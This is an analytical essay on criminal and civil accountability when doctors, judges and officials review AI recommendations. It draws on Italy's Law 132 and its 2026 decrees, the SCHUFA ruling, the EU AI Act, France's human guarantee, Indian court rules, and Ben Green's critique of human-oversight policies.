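Vasquez was at fault, because watching the road was her job. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task in which attention predictably fades, and had removed several safeguards against her lapses. She was convicted, so the case is not a simple responsibility gap. The problem is that criminal blame fell on one employee, while the company that designed her job only paid compensation.

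A doctor who reviews an AI's advice could end up in the same position as Vasquez. She may have two minutes per patient, no information about the system's error rate and a manager who complains when she orders too many scans. Her decision is recorded under her name whether she follows wrong advice or overrides correct advice. Unlike Vasquez, she can question the patient and order a test, which gives her more control but also makes her easier to blame.

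By October 2026 there was no public record of a prosecutor charging a clinician for following or rejecting an AI system's advice. This is weak evidence of a gap in accountability, since prosecutors rarely charge clinicians over patient care anyway. An English case involving an ordinary computer failure suggests how such a prosecution might go. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor in Leicester, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. She had made serious mistakes, and the jury held her criminally responsible even though she was covering for absent colleagues and a hospital computer failure that day had delayed the boy's blood results.

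Prosecutors could reduce the risk of blaming a doctor for failures outside the doctor's control by investigating the organisation before deciding whether to charge the doctor. They would need the AI system's test results, the staffing rota, the record of earlier complaints and the log from the night of the death. Legislators could also tie a person's criminal responsibility to how much control they actually had over the system, as Italy's parliament has instructed its government to do.

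## Italy's law reserving medical and judicial decisions for humans

Italy's parliament gave that instruction in Law 132 of 23 September 2025, which also reserves medical and judicial decisions for humans. The law came into force on 10 October. *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Italian Parliament, 2025) specifies who must decide but contains almost nothing about how they should do it.

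### The doctor's decision and the magistrate's

Under Article 7, AI may support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but a doctor must always make the decision. Patients have a right to know about the use of AI. The systems must be reliable and periodically checked, and may not restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds. California's SB 1120 also allows other qualified health professionals to decide on refusals of care, whereas the Italian article mentions only doctors. The national federation of doctors' associations (FNOMCeO) sent the article to local presidents in its *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025) under the heading "Atto medico" (medical act), a term for work reserved for doctors.

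Under Article 15, whenever courts use AI, the magistrate alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what ruling to make. (In Italy, "magistrate" includes prosecutors as well as judges.) Until the European Union's AI Act is fully in effect, the Ministry of Justice must authorise any use of AI in the ordinary courts. This gives the government control over judges' tools, which is in tension with the judicial independence that supporters of a right to a human judge want to protect.

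The law most clearly affects systems that act alone. Doctronic could probably run the first phase of its Utah trial in Italy, because a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The second phase would break Article 7, because the patient could collect the drug before a doctor had made any decision.

Neither article defines a decision or requires the doctor or magistrate to spend any time on the case or keep a record of their reasoning. A doctor who approves AI recommendations without reading them has still formally made the decisions. Article 15 reserves decisions for the judge but not the writing of the judgment, so a judge who reaches a verdict and has software write the reasons may well be complying with it.

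Neither article sets a penalty. Under Italian criminal procedure, breaking a rule voids an act only where the law says so, although a judgment that lacks reasons is void. An Italian appeal court that found a stray line like Judge Richeri's would therefore face much the same choice as the courts in Chubut.

Article 13 of the law requires lawyers and other professionals to tell clients which AI systems they use. But Article 15 puts no such duty on magistrates, so a defendant has no matching right to know whether his judge used AI. A patient's right under Article 7 is also limited, because it covers whether AI was used but not what it recommended or whether the doctor agreed.

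### The decrees of autumn 2026

Article 24 gave the government twelve months to write detailed rules. The government had to create offences for endangering life by failing to adopt safety measures for AI. It also had to clarify when people are criminally responsible for offences involving AI, taking into account their "actual level of control" over the system.

The government issued two decrees in time. According to In Terris' *Competenze e governance dell’IA* (2026), Decree 160 of 9 September took effect on 30 September, and Decree 179 of 7 October on 23 October. At the press conference, Deputy Justice Minister Francesco Paolo Sisto said that decisions remain human and "the machine decides nothing", as Domani's *L’Ia all’italiana* reports.

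Decree 160 contains the criminal rules. Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) describes a new Article 437-bis of the penal code, which applies only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. It creates four offences:

- Someone deliberately omits the technical safety measures required when designing, training, producing or selling a system, or omits human oversight. If this endangers life or safety, the penalty is one to five years in prison.
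- Someone commits the same omission through gross negligence. The penalty is lower.
- Someone tampers with a system and endangers life or safety. The penalty is two to six years.
- A professional user intentionally omits human oversight, with the same kind of danger.

The prison terms are longer if the danger is to state security. Companies face a fine of 600 to 1,000 "quotas", or about €155,000 to €1.55 million at their statutory value. A court can also bar them from contracts with public bodies, which might worry a firm that sells software to hospitals more than the fine would.

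Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* (2026) points out that danger is enough for a conviction, even without injury. A manslaughter charge over the woman with the torn aorta could fail if the prosecutor could not prove that surgery would have saved her. Under Italy's law, a prosecutor would only have to prove that omitting oversight put her life at risk. The obvious defendant would be the manager who took the doctors out of the process and left patients to the chatbot.

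The decree follows the instruction about control only loosely. None of the four offences depends on how much control the defendant had. The level of fault required depends on the defendant's role. Those responsible for a system's design or sale can be convicted for gross negligence, but professional users only if they acted intentionally. Developers do usually have more control over how safe the software is, but a hospital manager controls how many cases each doctor has to check. If the manager carelessly sets a quota that makes real checking impossible, he has probably not omitted oversight intentionally, and the new article would not apply to him.

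Italy's ordinary offence of negligent homicide would still apply if a patient died, and it does not require gross negligence. It applies more easily to the doctor who signed than to the manager who set the quota, although a 2017 law protects doctors in some cases when they follow official guidelines. The new rules therefore do little to prevent an outcome like that of the Uber crash, where Rafaela Vasquez was convicted but the company that designed her job was not.

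Decree 160 made compensation easier to obtain, partly filling the gap left when the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. If a defendant has broken the rules, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). NT+ Diritto's *IA, responsabilità civile rafforzata e nuovo reato* reports that the June draft also gave injured people access to the system's technical documents and let them sue the insurer directly.

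The decrees set stricter rules for human review in policing and employment than Law 132 sets for hospitals and courts. When police use an AI result in a measure that affects someone's legal position, a qualified person must review the result and document the review. Employers may not leave decisions on hiring, discipline or dismissal entirely to software. Domani's *Decreto sull'Ai, ecco come funzioneranno i controlli su lavoro, scuola e professioni* (2026) reports that workers must be able to learn how far AI influenced a decision about them and what part a human played in it. Patients and defendants have no equivalent right under Articles 7 and 15. The employment rules still let employers screen applicants with software, which can reject some of them before anyone reads their applications.

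### When a score counts as a decision

Italy's law adds to older European rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

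The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the article by adding a human signature, but the EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's probability of repaying a loan, and a bank had refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

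This reasoning would suit the dispute over nH Predict well. If UnitedHealth's staff almost always ended care on the date the program predicted, as the plaintiffs allege, the prediction would count as the decision no matter how many doctors signed. Virginia's judges, by contrast, followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for an alternative to custody, so it would be hard to argue that the tool was deciding for them. (The comparison is only an illustration. Neither American case falls under EU law, and a separate directive covers police and criminal courts.)

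The ruling leaves open how to tell strong reliance on a program from independent agreement with it. A doctor who follows an accurate program in 95 cases out of 100 might have examined all of them and disagreed with five, or might have approved almost everything without reading it. The pattern of refusals was enough to show strong reliance in the SCHUFA case, but such patterns will often be ambiguous.

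In the later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case of February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. Eric Loomis had no comparable protection in his Wisconsin case.

### Oversight by design, and its later dates

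The GDPR gives rights to the person affected, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

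Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. Experiments with doctors suggest that awareness is not enough, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed flawed advice. The Act does ask for oversight to be effective, so regulators could insist on evidence of performance, but the article sets no measure of it.

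The Act's high-risk list includes AI intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It leaves out purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. A system can also be exempt if it only improves the result of work that a person has already finished. The Act therefore treats tidying a judge's draft differently from composing the reasons, a distinction that Judge Zacchino could not apply to Richeri's text. General chatbots are harder to classify, because the classification depends largely on the purpose for which the maker supplies a system, and general chatbots are not sold as tools for judging.

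These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to two different dates:

| Use of AI | Why it counts as high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Helping judges interpret facts and law | Named in the Act's list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Named in the same list | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | Covered by EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |

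The delay also affects Italy's new offences, which apply to people who omit measures for high-risk systems. The EU duties that define many of those measures start only in 2027 and 2028, so a defendant charged before then could argue that no rule yet required the measures he omitted. The delay presumably also prolongs the period in which Italy's justice ministry authorises the courts' AI tools.

### The French human guarantee and the rules for courts

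France legislated on medical AI four years before Italy. Its bioethics law of August 2021 added an article to the public health code commonly called the "human guarantee". A health professional who uses a device based on machine learning must make sure that the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, is told the results. The professionals concerned must be able to see the patient's data and the results. The designers must make sure that users can understand how the device works.

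Unlike Italy's, the French article does not expressly reserve the decision for the doctor. It focuses on what people need to know to question the software's results. A French patient who hears that the software suspected a tumour can ask her doctor why he disagrees, while an Italian patient who knows only that the hospital used AI has less to ask about. Supporters of the French idea also propose that panels of doctors and patients' representatives regularly review a sample of the system's results, which might reveal a pattern of errors that no single doctor sees.

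UNESCO published guidelines for the use of AI in courts in December 2025. Their 15 principles emphasise human oversight and auditable AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). The guidelines are for both individual judges and court systems. UNESCO hopes that governments will use them as a benchmark, but they are not binding. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted its own *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) in the same week.

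India's Supreme Court went into more detail in June 2026, when its AI committee published draft regulations for courts across the country. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft in November. Even when final, they would not bind every court at once, because the chief justice of each high court would choose when they take effect there (The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026)).

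The draft shares Italy's basic rule. AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgement", as quoted in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), and no court may reach an outcome by algorithm alone. The draft goes further than Italy in three ways. Courts would have to tell the parties about any material assistance from AI. Judges and staff could not excuse a wrong decision by blaming the software, as Financial Express' *Supreme Court’s AI framework explained* (2026) notes. Courts also could not use AI to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, assess eligibility for bail or judge whether a witness is credible, and no authority could later grant an exception to that ban.

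The same draft creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI and directs courts to look for opportunities to use it. Mondaq's *Human Primacy In The Age Of Algorithms* (2026) reports that a human must review every output, but that officials may skip verification if they record their reasons. A court with a long backlog could easily give that as its reason. If the final version keeps this exception, how well the review requirement works will depend largely on whether anyone reads those records.

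Some Indian courts have binding policies. In April 2026 the Gujarat High Court banned AI from judicial reasoning and from drafting the substance of orders, but it lets judges use AI to improve their language. Breaches count as professional misconduct, according to The Indian Express' *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy*. Italy's Article 15 has no such penalty. A disciplinary body would still have to establish whether the judge or the software had done the reasoning.

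### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person in charge of a machine can catch its mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He cited research suggesting that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is. He argued that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes officials and the public more willing to accept a faulty or controversial system. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the person who was supposed to be checking.

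The Loomis case fits the second step. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores, whose formula is secret, partly because judges remained free to disregard them. Using the scores would have been harder to defend without that freedom.

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 also illustrates the shift of blame, by making the official who uses AI in public administration the *only* person responsible for the resulting measure. This prevents officials from blaming the computer, which benefits citizens who want an answer. But the official may not have chosen the system, seen its error rate or had time to examine the file.

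Green's claim about human ability is too broad if it covers every form of oversight. Radiologists in the MASAI trial did better with AI than pairs of radiologists did without it, and Kentucky's judges did not defer to their algorithm for long. Most of the experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice contained unrealistically many errors. Green's survey covered government policies, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to hospitals. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a legislature cannot know whether a human check works until somebody has tested it.

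Defenders of Italy's law can also argue that it has a purpose besides catching errors. A patient may want a doctor to be answerable for her treatment even if the doctor never improves on the software. This is a good reason to require a human decision, and Green's evidence does not refute it. But it does not justify nominal review, because a doctor who has not looked at the case cannot explain the decision to the patient.

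Green would keep human oversight but move the main burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. A public agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human check works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. This process would be slow for software that changes every few months, and the public could reject a useful system for bad reasons. But the debate would at least happen earlier, while the system is still easy to refuse.

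### Testing the check before relying on it

A proper test would compare people working alone, the machine working alone, and people checking the machine, but MASAI did not test the machine alone. If people checking the machine make as many serious errors as the machine alone, the check does not improve accuracy, and its defenders would have to justify it on other grounds.

Courts usually have no later event to show whether a decision was right, but they could test whether judges catch clear mistakes in AI drafts. Judges could receive simulated files with drafts that cite an invented precedent or describe a video as shown when it was not, and the court would count how many judges noticed. Italy's justice ministry already has to authorise AI in the ordinary courts, so it could make such a test a condition of approval without a new law. The test would show only whether judges catch factual and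 legal slips, not whether they would accept a weak argument because it reads well.

### Time and reasons

A reviewer also needs time. Suppose a doctor spends eight minutes on each of 60 files in an eight-hour day, and software halves the time she needs for each file. If the hospital then gives her 120 files, she has four minutes for each, and any delay in checking one file takes time from another. If it gives her 90, she still reviews 50% more files than before, but she has more than five minutes for each and some room to investigate a doubtful case.

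Law 132 requires public bodies to carry it out with their existing resources, apart from a small budget for the foreign ministry's AI projects. A hospital or court that wants to give doctors or judges more time to make decisions therefore has to cut something else or set aside some of the time that AI saves.

If a doctor has to explain herself only when she rejects the machine's advice, agreeing takes one click instead of a paragraph, which pushes her towards agreement on a busy day. Another repair is therefore to require a short reason either way, which would remove the difference and leave something for a patient or an appeal court to examine. A useful reason would mention a fact about the case, such as equal blood pressure in both arms, not just "I agree with the system".

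A language model can write the reason too, which weakens this safeguard. A record of the person's own view, made before she sees the output, is harder to fake, provided she cannot consult another AI first. But making one takes longer, so hospitals and courts might use this method only for serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

### Auditing the approvals

Inspectors might be tempted to judge reviewers by how often they approve the machine's output. That figure says little by itself. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors and never rejects a correct output, she approves

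1 − *ec*

of all outputs, while errors take effect in a share *e*(1 − *c*). Three invented reviewers, each with 1,000 cases, show the problem:

| Machine's errors | Share the reviewer catches | Outputs approved | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 950 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 950 | 50 |
| 200 | 25% | 950 | 150 |

All three approve 95 per cent, although one is an excellent check on a good machine and another lets through 150 mistakes made by a poor one. A court applying the SCHUFA ruling faces the same difficulty if it knows only how often staff follow a score.

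To tell them apart, an auditor has to learn *c*. The auditor can have independent experts re-examine a random sample of approved cases, or plant known errors among the reviewer's files and remove them before they affect anyone. If the reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate is probably between about 46 and 74 per cent. That estimate is imprecise for one person, but it is enough to identify someone who catches almost nothing, and results from a whole department would be much more exact.

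Planting false drafts in real trials would be unacceptable, because a judge who missed one could wrongly convict somebody. Courts would have to test judges on training files instead, but the judges would know they were being tested and might take more care. The auditor should answer to the judiciary's governing body and not to the ministry, or the government would gain a way to pressure judges whose rulings it dislikes.

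### What to ban outright

If a check fails its test and the possible harm is serious, the remaining option is to avoid using the machine for that purpose. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to think for oneself, because an inspector can find out whether a risk score is in the court file but cannot see how much it influenced the judge. India's draft therefore offers defendants firmer protection than Wisconsin's list of warnings.

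India's ban would give up whatever a machine would have done better, including the gains that the New York bail research predicts, even if a future system proved fair and accurate. A ban that a legislature had to reconsider every few years would avoid some of this loss, but the Indian draft deliberately makes its ban permanent so that no later authority can weaken it under pressure.

A narrower law can ban automatic decisions only where a mistake would do more harm. California's SB 1120 reserves refusals of care, but not approvals, for a health professional. An insurer can therefore approve routine treatment at once and save its doctors' time for cases in which a patient might go without care. Italy's Article 7 makes no such distinction. But California's rule would be dangerous for prescription renewals, where a wrong approval can do more harm than a wrong refusal. A legislature that wants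 to ban automatic decisions in one direction has to work out, for each use, which mistake would be harder for the patient or defendant to undo.
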